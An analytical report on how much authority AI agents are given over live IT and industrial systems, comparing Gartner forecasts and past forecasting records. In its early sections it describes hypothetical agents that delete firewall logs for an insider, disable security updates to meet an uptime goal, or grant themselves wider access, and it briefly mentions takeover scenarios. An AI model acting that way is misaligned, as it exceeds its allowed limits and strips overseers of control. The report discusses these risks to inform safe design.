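# The projected growth of AI authority in IT and infrastructure operations

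## What it means to give an AI authority over operations

IT and infrastructure operations is the work of keeping computer systems, networks and industrial equipment running after they are built. Organisations have automated parts of this work for decades. They are now adding AI agents, which use an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools as well as answer questions. Analysts and vendors expect these agents to run networks, clouds and industrial plants within a few years, with people stepping in only when something unusual happens. This forecast is about authority, meaning what an AI may do to a live system without asking for approval. Figures for how many organisations use AI, or how capable it is, are poor measures of how much authority it has been given.

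### The work itself

When a web server slows down, someone has to notice, find out why, and get it back to normal. Monitoring software collects measurements such as processor load, free disk space and error counts, and raises an alert when one of them crosses a threshold. An engineer then works out the cause and changes a setting, the version of a program, or the number of servers sharing the load. If a service has gone down altogether, engineers restore it before explaining the failure. Google's *Eliminating Toil*, a chapter of a handbook on running large services, lists routine tasks such as freeing disk space, restarting applications that leak memory and filing requests for new hard drives. Google calls the repetitive part of the job "toil" and caps operational work at half of a reliability team's time. An earlier chapter of the same name opens with a maxim from the Google engineer Carla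 Geisser that a system has a bug if a person must touch it during normal operations.

All of that is IT operations, which looks after networks, servers and clouds. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, pumps, turbines and breakers. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, rebooting is an acceptable response in IT but may not be in a plant, because the process has to keep going. Plant owners plan outages days or weeks ahead and put human safety first. Permission to restart machines is therefore a more serious power in a refinery than in an office network.

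### Machines that already act alone

IT and infrastructure operations both had machines that acted on their own before they used AI. In a typical industrial control loop, a sensor measures something such as the pressure in a pipe, a controller compares the reading with a target, an actuator opens or shuts a valve, and the sensor measures again. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes and notes that people may be unable to keep up reliably. Engineers call a loop closed when automation repeatedly measures a system, decides what to do and acts on it with no person between the steps.

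*The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes the database behind the company's advertising products, which ran as several copies, one of them the master. Whenever the master's machine failed or needed a reboot, somebody had to move the master role to another copy, which took 30 to 90 minutes. When the team decided to run the database on shared machines, it expected several such moves every week, and each could cause less than 30 seconds of downtime, which no manual procedure could achieve. In 2009 the team finished a program named Decider, which completed the move in under 30 seconds 95% of the time, and a failure of one database task no longer woke anybody up.

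Decider is scripted automation, meaning software that follows rules its engineers wrote in advance. It had authority over an important system and took individual actions without human approval. Scripts with such authority can also do damage. The same Google chapter describes how engineers set up a large storage cluster and left the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, a piece of automation treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and wiped the whole cluster. The data survived because live copies existed elsewhere.

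Unlike a script, an AI agent chooses which steps to take. Microsoft, which sells an operations agent called Azure SRE Agent for its Azure cloud, says that a script runs the same action whatever the context, whereas the agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart one time and extra capacity another. Engineers can read a script beforehand and see everything it could do, even if, as the wiped cluster shows, they may not foresee when it will do it. With an agent, they supply a goal and a set of tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, gives "minimise downtime for this server" as a typical goal and warns that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. Engineers therefore have to limit an agent largely from outside,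 through the permissions it holds and the points at which a person must agree.

The boundary between scripts and agents is less clear in practice. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital-sector regulator, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent and that some software agents follow fixed rules.

### Five questions about delegated authority

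Delegated authority is the set of actions an AI may take on live systems without a person approving each one. The word "delegated" matters. As Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue, delegation goes beyond splitting a job into pieces, because it also assigns responsibility and authority, and somebody must answer for the outcome. Five questions pin down how much an organisation has delegated:

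1. Which systems does the authority cover?
2. Which actions may the AI take on them?
3. Can anyone undo those actions?
4. Who approves, and when?
5. Who can revoke the authority?

There is a long tradition of rating automation with a single number, which is simple but can merge things that vary separately. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the tradition to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines from a distance. Carmakers also use numbered levels for driving automation, and telecom operators use them for their networks. IMDA instead separates an agent's "action-space", meaning the systems and actions open to it, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself when and how to act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a similar separation with the example of an agent that runs all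 day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has a great deal of autonomy and almost no power.

An agent's authority depends mainly on whether it can act on production systems, which customers depend on, or only on test copies, and on whether it can write or only read. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, but Google's engineers warn that careless reads can overload a device and cause an outage. An agent's permissions also matter more than its written job description. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent that has broad write access so it can install security patches. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

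Reversibility is a matter of degree. Tomašev and colleagues count deleting a database or sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting the email as reversible. Many operations tasks fall in between, such as restarting a service, which briefly interrupts users in a way that can't be undone even though the service recovers.

Arrangements differ most visibly in how they handle approval. Under prior approval, which the industry often calls "human in the loop", a person must accept each action before it takes effect. Under review by exception, the system acts alone, and people look only at cases it flags or that go wrong. A closed loop may run under review by exception or with no human review at all. The six agencies want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. They also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as system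 resets and the deletion of critical records. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well before. An approver who has accepted two hundred actions may no longer be checking much, so prior approval can be closer to review by exception in practice.

Revoking an AI's authority is harder than flipping a switch. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, argues that revocation should invalidate active credentials and stop automated work already in the queue.

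[Correction: the sentence above names the paper twice. It should read: "*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, holds that revocation should invalidate active credentials and stop automated work already in the queue."]

An agent may also hold authority from more than one person. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If one manager withdraws permission, the agent can therefore continue under another's. Published takeover scenarios, in which an AI with unintended goals gains control permanently, also depend on whether people can take control back.

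### A disk fills up

Google's handbook describes an engineer, Anne, who logs in to a web server when its folder for temporary files is 95% full and looks for old log files to delete. A full disk can stop programs from writing data and bring the service down. According to the handbook, it would be better for a script to delete the files, better still if the script ran without Anne, and best if someone patched the software so that the folder stopped filling. Suppose Anne's employer brings in an AI instead.

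In the most cautious arrangement, the AI only sends alerts. It reads the disk measurements, calculates that the disk will be full at four in the morning, and messages Anne. It may be very good at this, but it cannot change anything on the server.

An AI that proposes a fix also diagnoses the problem. It tells Anne that somebody left a debugging option on, and suggests deleting logs more than a week old and switching the option off. Anne types the commands herself. The AI now influences what happens, though its permissions may be the same as before.

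When the AI can make a fix after approval, the same message arrives with two buttons, Approve and Deny, and the AI runs the commands if Anne agrees. The AI needs write access to do this, and the approval step limits its use of that access, so it matters which actions require approval. In the Review mode of Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft shows the buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent decides on its own whether to send emails and chat messages unless the customer adds further controls.

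In the next arrangement, the AI fixes the disk and then reports. When the disk is 95% full, it deletes the old logs, checks that space has returned, and leaves a note that Anne may or may not read in the morning. This is the first arrangement in which the AI has delegated authority over the server, and the choice of remedy starts to matter. The deleted logs might have held the only trace of a break-in, and the six agencies want a person to approve any request to delete logs. Enlarging the disk costs money but destroys no data. Anne's employer could sensibly let the AI take one of these actions without approval but not the other.

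Finally, the AI may be able to change its own limits. Suppose the files filling the disk are in a folder it cannot access. It grants itself access, deletes them and reports success. The server may be in better shape than under any other arrangement, but the answers to the five questions now hold only until the AI changes them. The six agencies advise organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. The write commands that Microsoft lists for its agent include one that creates role assignments, the records of who may do what in an Azure account. Review mode requires approval for this command, but an agent in Autonomous mode whose permissions included granting roles could presumably use it without approval.

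| Arrangement | Can the AI change the server? | When does a person decide? | Nearest setting in Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | No | Before any fix | Read-only |
| Proposes a fix | No | Before any fix | Read-only |
| Fixes after approval | Yes | Before each change | Review |
| Fixes and reports | Yes | Afterwards, if at all | Autonomous |
| Changes its own limits | Yes, and its own access | Afterwards, if at all | Autonomous, with permission to assign roles |

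In every row of the table, Anne's employer could truthfully tell a survey that it "uses AI agents." The AI model could also be identical throughout, which is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Haight (2025), in *How AI agents will transform enterprise IT operations*, describes agents as designed to act independently of human intervention, a stricter definition that would exclude the top rows. But Microsoft gave its agent a read-only mode in which it inspects, reports and advises, and it was still an agent in that mode. Haight, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, also reports the firm's prediction that 60% of IT operations tools will include AI agents by 2028, which could come true with agents from any row.

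An agent's authority can vary even within one product. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that by default its agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. Review is still the agent's general default in the current documentation, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in production.

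## What analysts and vendors now forecast

Several companies that sell AI agents for IT operations advertise them with forecasts from Gartner, the research firm that employs Haight. Gartner's figures count different things, including enterprises, workflows, tools and agents, and only some concern what an AI may do without approval. The wording therefore matters, and vendors sometimes change it when they repeat a forecast.

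### Gartner's figures and what they count

Gartner forecasts that 70% of enterprises will deploy agentic AI, meaning AI agents and systems built from them, in their infrastructure operations by 2029, up from less than 5% in 2025. It published the forecast in reports dated 19 November and 4 December 2025, and three vendors advertise it, though not all in the same words. *The Future of I&O 2030* (2025), a page where the cloud-software company Kubermatic gives away the November report, describes enterprises deploying agentic AI "as a part of IT infrastructure operations" (I&O stands for infrastructure and operations). *Gartner Predicts 2026*, a page promoting the December report from Itential, which sells network-automation software, uses almost the same words. *Gartner® Report*, from PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, describes enterprises deploying agents "to simultaneously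 operate their IT infrastructure". This wording implies that agents run the infrastructure, whereas an enterprise with a single agent that sorts alerts would fit the wording on the other two pages.

The word "deploy" leaves open how many agents an enterprise has, which systems they work on, and whether they can change anything. According to Itential, Gartner advises starting with high-volume tasks such as merging duplicate alerts, sorting incidents and fixing known errors. A company could stop after the first two and count towards the 70% without ever letting an agent change a server. Haight, the first-named analyst on the December report, defines an agent as something that must act independently. If the report uses that definition, the 70% excludes purely advisory agents and the forecast is bolder, though an agent that reassigns support tickets by itself would still qualify.

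A second forecast from the December report looks more like a measure of authority, though a count of workflows gives the same weight to labelling a ticket as to restarting a database. According to Itential, the forecast is for "human-in-the-loop" to fall from 95% in IT operations workflows in 2025 to 40% by 2028, which probably refers to the share of workflows that people take part in. A company with people in 95 of its 100 workflows could match the forecast by handing 55 of them to agents, all of them alert sorting, ticket routing, diagnosis and status reports, while a person still approved every change to its production systems.

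It is also unclear which workflows Gartner means. Itential lists a sharp drop in human involvement in "agentic workflows" among the report's main findings. If the 95% refers only to those, the baseline describes the few agents that existed in 2025, and the forecast covers a small part of IT. If it refers to all IT operations, the baseline is puzzling, because *The Agentic I&O Era Is Here* (Rachels, 2026) cites a Gartner estimate that one-third of network tasks are already automated. Both figures can be true only if people still start or check most of the workflows that contain those tasks. Rachels, Itential's chief marketing officer, also repeats the forecast without the words "IT operations workflows", so it could seem to cover every use of agents.

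Gartner (2025) itself published the forecast that Haight reported, that 60% of IT operations tools will include agents by 2028, among the highlights of its London conference on 17 November 2025. The forecast is about what vendors will build, so it includes tools whose agents customers never switch on. Gartner (2025) had also predicted that August that 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Vendors also have some freedom in what they call an agent. Laske, Shetty and Matchett (2026), in *Hype Cycle for ITSM, 2026*, a Gartner report on software for handling IT faults and requests, judge that most AI products in that market have yet to deliver agentic features "beyond marketing hype".

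The London speakers, Autumn Stanish and Paul Delory, also predicted that only 15% of agents would be fully autonomous within seven years, or by late 2032. In a survey published that September, Gartner (2025) used "fully autonomous" for agents that need no human oversight. If the speakers meant the same, the 15% excludes agents under review by exception, because people still look at what those agents flag. Stanish and Delory gave the keynote again in Mumbai on 1 June 2026, and in its highlights Gartner (2026) repeated the 60% figure but left out the 15%. Gartner may still hold the prediction, since each set of highlights has only five points.

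On 26 May 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after production incidents. This time Gartner explained what it meant by autonomy, using four levels:

- Observe: the agent reads defined data sources and reports to the user who asked.
- Advise: the agent proposes actions, and people carry them out by hand.
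- Act with approval: the agent can change systems, but a person must approve every action.
- Act autonomously: the agent acts within set limits, and people review exceptions, audit logs and overall results.

The top level of Gartner's scale is what this report calls review by exception. A company that demotes an agent at that level takes back authority, for instance by requiring approval again. The scale has no level for an agent that can widen its own permissions, which is the last of the arrangements on Anne's server.

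Gartner's newest forecast is also its clearest about authority in IT. *Top AI trends in infrastructure and operations in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reported on 27 October that Gartner expects 50% of organisations to use AI agents "with minimal human involvement in IT operations" by 2030, up from nearly 0% in 2026. Jonathan Forest, a Gartner analyst who also worked on the December report, described the change as a move from human-in-the-loop to "human-on-the-loop" operations. The latter phrase usually means that a supervisor can step in but doesn't approve each action. The forecast still sets no threshold for "minimal", so an organisation might qualify by letting agents run one small part of its IT.

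In a guest article for the trade publication CIO Dive, Stanish forecasts that nearly a third of organisations will run 80% of their digital workplace services (the devices, software and support that employees use) autonomously by 2030, up from 0% in 2025. An agent that resets a password has much less power than one that reconfigures a data centre network, and Stanish expects routine, low-impact work to become autonomous first. He or she also advises companies not to cut staff until they know how well the agents work.

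On 2 April 2026, Gartner (2026) also forecast that by 2028 more than half of enterprises will stop paying for AI that only assists and will prefer platforms that commit to finishing the work. Gartner distinguishes these platforms by whether the AI has "delegated authority to trigger actions across enterprise systems" within limits on policy and identity. This report uses "authority" in the same sense, although the forecast covers spending on business software as a whole.

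| Forecast | Published | What Gartner counts | Could it come true while people approve every change to live IT systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% deploy agentic AI in infrastructure operations by 2029 | November 2025 | Enterprises | Yes |
| Human-in-the-loop falls from 95% to 40% by 2028 | December 2025 | Workflows, possibly only agentic ones | Yes, if agents take over sorting and diagnosis |
| Agents in 60% of IT operations tools by 2028 | By November 2025 | Tools | Yes |
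| 15% fully autonomous within seven years | November 2025 | Agents | Yes, if the autonomous agents work outside IT or cannot change systems |
| 40% demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 | May 2026 | Enterprises | Yes, if the agents work outside IT |
| 50% use agents with minimal human involvement in IT operations by 2030 | October 2026 | Organisations | Only if "minimal involvement" covers agents that change nothing |

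### Which figures can be true together

The 60% and 70% forecasts are consistent with each other. Enterprises buy most of their operations tools, so if vendors add agents to those tools, many enterprises will deploy agents almost by default.

The October forecast goes further. If around 70% of enterprises are still deploying agents in 2030, about five in seven of them would have to use agents with minimal human involvement for the total to reach 50%. So Gartner expects most adopters to stop approving each action, at least for some of the work. The two forecasts may cover slightly different populations, since one refers to "enterprises" and the other to "organisations".

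Half of organisations could reach that point by 2030 even if only 15% of agents are fully autonomous by 2032, because the first figure counts organisations and the second counts agents. A company where six of forty agents run unsupervised counts in full towards the 50%, though only 15% of its agents are autonomous. The definitions also differ, since "minimal human involvement" is looser than needing no oversight.

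The fall from 95% to 40% is harder to reconcile with the October forecast. If the share of organisations using agents with minimal human involvement grows steadily from zero in 2026 to 50% in 2030, it would be 25% in 2028. If those organisations have removed people from every workflow, and all organisations have the same number of workflows, the other three-quarters would need people in only about 53% of their workflows for the overall figure to be 40% (0.75 × 53 ≈ 40). Gartner would then not be counting them as using agents with minimal human involvement, even though they had removed people from over two-fifths of their workflows.

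That is possible if the workflows are mostly alert sorting and ticket routing, or if Gartner was counting only agentic workflows. It is implausible if the 40% means that people will have stopped approving most changes to production systems by 2028. Gartner's October figure also starts from nearly 0% in 2026, which suggests that little of the fall had happened a year after the 95% baseline.

Chief information officers, who run company IT departments, expect slower change. In a July 2025 survey of more than 700 of them, they expected AI working alone to do 25% of IT work by 2030 and people using AI to do the other 75% (Gartner, 2025). This expectation and the 40% forecast can both hold only if the 60% of workflows that people leave by 2028 contain no more than a quarter of the work in 2030, which again suggests that those workflows are small, routine jobs.

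The prediction about demoted agents conflicts with the October baseline if both are about IT operations. Almost no organisations were using agents there with minimal human involvement in 2026, so 40% of enterprises could hardly take authority away from such agents by 2027. But Gartner's May announcement covers agents across the whole enterprise, and most of the demotions could happen in other departments. Gartner may also mean 40% of enterprises that have autonomous agents. An enterprise that demotes one agent out of fifty would count, so the forecast could come true while total delegated authority grows. Rachels also cites Gartner's warning that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, but companies can cancel a project before its agents have any authority.

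Laske and colleagues at Gartner put the use of "agent-centric" operations, in which a company organises its infrastructure work around AI agents, at 1% to 5% of the target audience in June 2026. In the same report, they put the use of AI applications for IT service management at 20% to 50%. Reorganising a department takes more than deploying an agent, so the first figure doesn't contradict the forecast of 70% by 2029. The two figures show that AI has spread much further than the way of working that Gartner expects to follow.

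### What vendors promise and what their products allow

Vendors describe their own products more cautiously than the forecasts they advertise. A marketing paper hosted by Microsoft describes agents that "autonomously observe, reason, and act" on IT problems, but "within defined guardrails and human oversight". Oversight could mean approving actions in advance or reviewing only exceptions, and Azure SRE Agent's defaults include both.

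Itential instead separates deciding from doing. Its agents, called FlowAgents, work out what to do but have no direct access to network equipment. They send requests to Itential's platform, which checks their permissions and carries out the action. Customers choose each agent's tools when they build it, and the platform checks those limits again when the agent runs. If an agent's only tool is a tested workflow for replacing a security certificate, it can decide when to replace one but cannot invent a new way of doing it. FlowAgents can also send commands straight to other systems' software interfaces through the platform, but customers then have to be much more careful about which commands they allow.

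Itential advertises approval gates and rollback "on every action", but the same page shows human involvement falling to 40%. That could not happen if a person had to approve every action. Software can also operate an approval gate, by approving requests that comply with written policy, and Itential doesn't specify whether people or software operate its customers' gates. If most gates are automatic, the agent has delegated authority over whatever the policy permits, and whoever writes the policy decides how much that is.

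Itential's closest thing to a roadmap is its statement that a customer, the US telecom company Lumen, runs more than 350 live workflows and is "on a path to 80% machine-to-machine operations". Itential gives no date for the 80% and doesn't explain what it is a percentage of. It also doesn't distinguish workflows directed by an agent from ordinary scripts, which could make up most of the 350. Itential reports that an unnamed telecom operator put five FlowAgents into production in four days, but doesn't describe what the agents are allowed to change. Rachels, writing for Itential in January 2026, advises companies to set up permissions, approvals and rollback before giving agents more autonomy.

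### How Gartner makes and sells its predictions

In *AI’s Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think*, Gartner says its best-known annual predictions, a list of ten, rest on "observable signals" and its experts' insight into how organisations are adapting. It gives no model or formula there that an outsider could rerun. Its analysts talk to many IT managers and vendors, so their judgement may be well informed. But a figure such as 70% is still a judgement, and without a margin of error a reader can't tell whether Gartner also considers 50% plausible.

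Gartner also selects its predictions for boldness. *AI Predicts 2026* (Chandrasekaran, Kandaswamy and colleagues, 2025) introduces its set as "our boldest and most impactful predictions". Joe Antelmi is an analyst on both that report and the December report on infrastructure. A set chosen for boldness will probably contain more predictions of large changes than one chosen for accuracy, even if the analysts believe every prediction in it.

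Gartner reserves the full reports for paying clients but publishes some of the numbers in press releases and conference highlights, which trade journalists then report. *AI is crucial to infrastructure and IT operations* (Woollacott, 2026) covered the October trends a day before Gibson did. Vendors also obtain the right to distribute whole reports, which they use to find customers. PagerDuty and Kubermatic offer theirs as downloads. Itential's page used to give readers the December report if they agreed to be contacted about its products, but it now sends them to Gartner, where they must be clients to read it.

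Vendors have little reason to distribute reports that make their markets look small, so the forecasts that reach the public through them are likely to be the optimistic ones. Some forecasts also serve as sales arguments. Next to a description of the agents it sells, Itential displays a Gartner prediction that organisations which fail to adopt agents for network operations will overspend on network management by 25% by 2030. Distribution by a vendor affects which reports people see more than what is in them. Faddom, a software vendor, hosts the report by Laske and colleagues, which names it as a sample vendor in one category. The hosted copy still includes the remark about marketing hype and a complaint about a "steady barrage" of it from vendors.

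Pessimistic forecasts have commercial uses too. Gartner ended its announcement about demoted agents by advertising conferences where its analysts would discuss agent autonomy. Managers have a reason to buy advice whether they worry about falling behind or about an incident.

In the small print on Itential's page, Gartner says that its research publications "consist of the opinions" of its research organisation and that readers should not take them as statements of fact. Gartner adds that it does not endorse any vendor its publications mention.

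## What became of earlier forecasts for networks and IT

Gartner calls its predictions opinions, but most include a number and a date, so readers can check them later. In the late 2010s, Gartner forecast that software would soon take over much of the work of configuring networks and handling IT faults, and network equipment makers made similar promises. Later measurements, where they exist, mostly show that the change came late or only in part. Several other forecasts can't be clearly scored because the available measurements cover something different from what Gartner forecast.

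### How intent-based networking works

Engineers have traditionally configured switches and routers one at a time, logging in to each device and typing commands at a command-line interface (CLI). If a supermarket chain wants its card terminals to reach only the company's payment server, an engineer has to find every device on the route, write rules for each one in its manufacturer's syntax, and log in to all of them. If a colleague later changes one of those devices for another reason, the terminals may be able to reach the rest of the network again, possibly without anyone noticing.

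In intent-based networking, the engineer states the result and leaves the rest to software. Lerner (2017), in *Intent-based networking*, listed four functions that such software needs. Andrew Lerner is a Gartner analyst who has worked on many of the firm's network forecasts. Together with the engineer's own statement, his functions make five steps:

1. State the intent. The engineer declares that card terminals may reach the payment server and nothing else.
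2. Translate it. The software works out the settings that each device needs and checks the design for mistakes.
3. Apply it. The software sends the settings to the devices.
4. Verify it. The software reads the live state of the network and compares it with the intent.
5. Correct any difference. If a colleague's change has opened a new route from the terminals, the software reacts.

The last two steps repeat for as long as the network runs, so a complete system is a closed loop. Its authority depends largely on how it reacts in the fifth step. Lerner's examples are blocking traffic, changing the network's capacity and notifying somebody. Software that blocks traffic by itself has delegated authority, and a mistaken block could stop every till in the chain. A company can also buy only the first three steps. Software then writes and installs the settings, but people still find and fix the faults.

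Computerworld quoted Lerner calling intent-based networking systems "a stark departure" from the way companies manage their networks. Cisco, the network-equipment maker, went further in its *Insights from Gartner ITxpo Orlando*, calling the approach "the holy grail of networking". Lerner was more cautious in his own article, where he wrote that there is always a "next big thing" in networking, named three from the previous five years, and expected intent-based networking to take several years to become mainstream.

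### The command line

Gartner estimated that 85% of network operations teams used the command line as their main interface at the end of 2016. In *Predicts 2017*, it forecast that only 30% would still do so by 2020. According to Network Computing's *Gartner: CLI Use Will Dwindle By 2020*, the firm reasoned that companies wanted faster changes, that manual changes were the main cause of network outages, and that companies would replace more than half of their installed equipment with equipment that relied less on the command line. Gartner still expected engineers to use the command line for difficult troubleshooting and tests.

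Ramamoorthy's *CLI For Network Changes?* describes the closest measurement, a survey of more than 550 enterprises for AppViewX's 2020 report on network automation. Half made most of their network changes by typing commands on individual devices, and another third used the equipment vendor's own management software. If Gartner's and AppViewX's figures are comparable, the share fell from 85% to 50%, about two-thirds of the way to the forecast. They may not be comparable, because AppViewX asked how enterprises made network changes, while Gartner's forecast was about the interface that teams mainly used for all their work. AppViewX sells automation software, so it also had a commercial reason to make manual work look common.

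Other evidence from around that time points to an even slower decline. Before the deadline, Network Computing reported Lerner's estimate that at least 70% of Gartner's clients still relied on manual configuration by command line. The network equipment maker Juniper Networks conceded in a blog post after its own 2019 survey that the command line "still dominates" for most practitioners. By any of these figures, the decline was slower than Gartner forecast.

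Even a correct forecast would have provided little information about authority, because an engineer who switches from typing commands to using a vendor's management screen still decides on every change.

### Intent-based networks

Gartner made two forecasts for intent-based networking about a year apart. According to Network Computing, it first expected 10% of enterprises to use intent-driven tools, up from none, apparently by 2020. In December 2017, Munch, To and colleagues forecast in *Gartner Analysis & Predictions* that more than 1,000 large enterprises would run intent-based systems in production by 2020, up from fewer than 15.

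The December forecast was probably much more modest. Gartner later estimated that SD-WAN, a technology for linking branch offices, had about 120,000 customers, more than half of its potential buyers. That implies 120,000 to 240,000 potential buyers. If the market for intent-based networking is about the same size, 10% of it would be at least 12,000 enterprises.

Even the forecast of 1,000 was too high. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Enterprise Networking, 2023* (2023) put full deployments at fewer than 1,000, and market penetration at less than 1%, three years after the deadline. Munch and colleagues never specified full deployments, but the two counts are probably of much the same thing. Lerner worked on their report and also wrote the 2023 entry, and his four functions from early 2017 are close to the 2023 definition.

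Many customers also expected faster adoption. Cisco surveyed more than 2,000 IT leaders and network strategists for a report on 2020 trends. Only 4% said they had a full intent-based network across their whole organisation, but 35% expected to have one within two years. Gartner's figure of less than 1% dates from after those two years. It is also lower than Cisco's earlier 4%, so Cisco's respondents probably overrated their own networks. Cisco sells intent-based products, and its sample may also have included many of its customers.

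Companies did buy parts of the loop. In 2023 Gartner observed "incremental adoption" of network automation, configuration checks and network assurance, which is software that verifies whether a network behaves as its owners want. In Cisco's survey, 64% of organisations had automated their data centre networks with a central controller, a program that configures many devices at once. Gartner estimated in 2023 that only 1% to 5% of potential buyers used network assurance. Companies therefore automated the "apply" step much more than the "verify" step, which a network needs in order to correct itself.

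Cisco wrote that earlier software had mostly automated network setup, while 73% of organisations spent more than half of their resources on troubleshooting and repair.

Juniper Networks promoted a similar ambition under the name Self-Driving Network. The slogan had no deadline or measurable target, so nobody can score it as a forecast, but Juniper's publications show how far its customers were from it. In a post about its 2019 report on network automation, Juniper called it "absolutely alarming how little adoption has actually taken place". A year later it announced that the automation revolution was "well underway", citing the 71% of enterprises that used some type of network automation. About a quarter had only begun to go beyond the command line with basic scripts, and the 71% presumably includes companies with as little as one script.

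The meaning of the labels also shifted as vendors adopted them. Software-defined networking (SDN) originally meant separating the software that decides where traffic goes from the devices that carry it. In 2023 Gartner declared SDN obsolete, with less than 1% penetration, and complained that vendors had come to use the term for almost anything new in networking. Cisco called SDN "hugely successful", but it was counting any network automated by a central controller and acknowledged that the stricter version had never caught on. A forecast about SDN could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on which definition was used. Gartner also advised its readers to "tune out" the marketing of products labelled as intent-based networking.

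### Automating half of the work

Gartner's later forecasts cover how much network work companies automate. In a July 2023 report quoted by NetBrain, which sells network-automation software, Gartner predicted that 25% of enterprises would automate more than half of their network activities by 2025, up from fewer than 8% in early 2022. In September 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted 30% by 2026, up from under 10% in mid-2023. The two forecasts are compatible, but the mid-2023 figure made the first look less likely to come true. The share had apparently risen by only a couple of points in a year and a half, and would have to triple in about three years to reach 30%.

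The best measure so far comes from Gartner's own market guide, dated 29 April 2026. *AI is Reshaping Network Automation*, a page where the vendor BackBox advertises the guide, quotes an estimate that more than 65% of enterprise networking activities remain manual. That is little changed from the 67% in the previous year's guide, as reported in NetBrain's *The Substitution Decision*.

An average can't show whether a forecast about the share of enterprises above a threshold was right. If 30% of enterprises had automated 60% of their work and the rest had automated 24%, the average would be about 35% and Gartner's forecast would be right. But if the share of heavily automated enterprises were tripling, the average should probably have risen by more than two points in a year.

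Other surveys have produced much higher numbers. NetBrain sponsored a survey of 400 North American networking professionals, run by the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group (NetBrain, 2025). On average, respondents had automated just under 50% of network tasks, with wide differences between organisations. Far more than 30% of organisations could therefore easily have automated more than half of their network tasks, in which case Gartner's forecast came true.

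*2023 State of Network Automation Survey Results* (Grundemann, 2023) reports answers from 78 people who responded to an invitation at a conference for network operators. Of these, 28 (36%) put their level of automation above 50%, whereas Gartner's baseline estimate for almost exactly the same date was under 10%. Volunteers at such a conference are likely to be unusually interested in automation, and only 13 of the 78 worked on enterprise IT networks, while 23 worked for internet providers. Gartner's estimate is probably closer to the truth for ordinary companies, though Gartner doesn't explain how it arrived at it.

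Whichever figure is right, it counts scripts and scheduled jobs as well as AI. According to Itential's *2026 Market Guide for Network Automation Platforms* (2026), a summary of the Gartner guide, nearly every enterprise runs several network automation tools, but most of the work is still manual. Some practitioners see little change. In April 2026 the network engineer Urs Baumann said on a podcast that he could still use his slides from ten years earlier (*State of Network Automation with Urs Baumann*, 2026).

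### AIOps

Gartner made similar forecasts about AIOps, the use of machine learning on monitoring data to detect, explain and sometimes fix IT faults. The name was originally short for "algorithmic IT operations". In April 2017 Gartner (2017) predicted that 25% of global enterprises would have "strategically implemented" an AIOps platform by 2019, and that each platform would support two or more major IT operations functions.

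Gartner analyst Pankaj Prasad said these platforms would mainly process the stream of events from monitoring tools, exchange information with service-desk software, and possibly connect to automation tools that carried out the platform's advice. He saw analytics in general moving from recommending the best action to triggering it. However, the forecast counted platforms whether or not they made changes to servers.

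Gartner probably missed even this target. *Machine Learning for Operations*, a short Linux.com article, cites a Gartner survey in which the most popular use of AI in IT operations was analysing big data, at 18%, followed by service desk chatbots at 15%. Another 30% planned to have chatbots by the end of 2019, so the survey took place before the deadline. If no single use of AI had reached 20%, it is unlikely that 25% of enterprises had a platform serving two functions by the deadline, though some may have bought one in the last few months.

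The same article repeats a Gartner prediction that 40% of large enterprises would use machine learning by 2022 "to support or even partly replace" monitoring, service desk and automation processes. The wording makes this very hard to score. Monitoring software that uses machine learning to spot unusual readings would arguably count as support, and by that standard 40% may have been easy to reach. If the test is replacing people's work, Gartner's 2023 figures suggest that adoption fell short of 40%, at least in some areas. Gartner estimated that under 1% of potential buyers used AI to recommend network fixes. Between 20% and 50% had tools that monitor what users experience, but very few vendors of those tools could automate a repair.

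AIOps products ended up mostly sorting alerts. Larger enterprises have five to 50 monitoring tools, according to Gartner's 2025 guide as quoted by Selector, an AIOps vendor. If a switch in a data centre fails and forty servers behind it become unreachable, one tool might report the servers, another a database that has stopped responding, and a third a slow website. An AIOps product compares the timing of the alerts with a map of how the systems depend on each other, and groups hundreds of alerts into one incident. It can then add the service affected, recent changes, similar earlier incidents, and a suggested fix.

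Gartner found that companies often gave the reduction in alerts as their main or only reason for buying these products. In extreme cases the products cut the events that need a person by 95% or more, which would leave a team that had faced 10,000 events a day with 500 or fewer. This shifts substantial work to software and lets it decide which alerts people never see. In the example of Anne's full disk, though, most of these products would still only send an alert or propose a fix.

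In 2025 Gartner renamed the AIOps platforms market "event intelligence solutions", which refers to the narrower job of handling events. In an explanation quoted by Selector, Gartner said vendors in several markets had used the old term without an agreed definition. It said this and the hype around AI had left infrastructure managers confused and disillusioned, with expectations that "have not been met". Prasad had warned in 2017 that the main obstacle for buyers was separating marketing jargon from actual capability.

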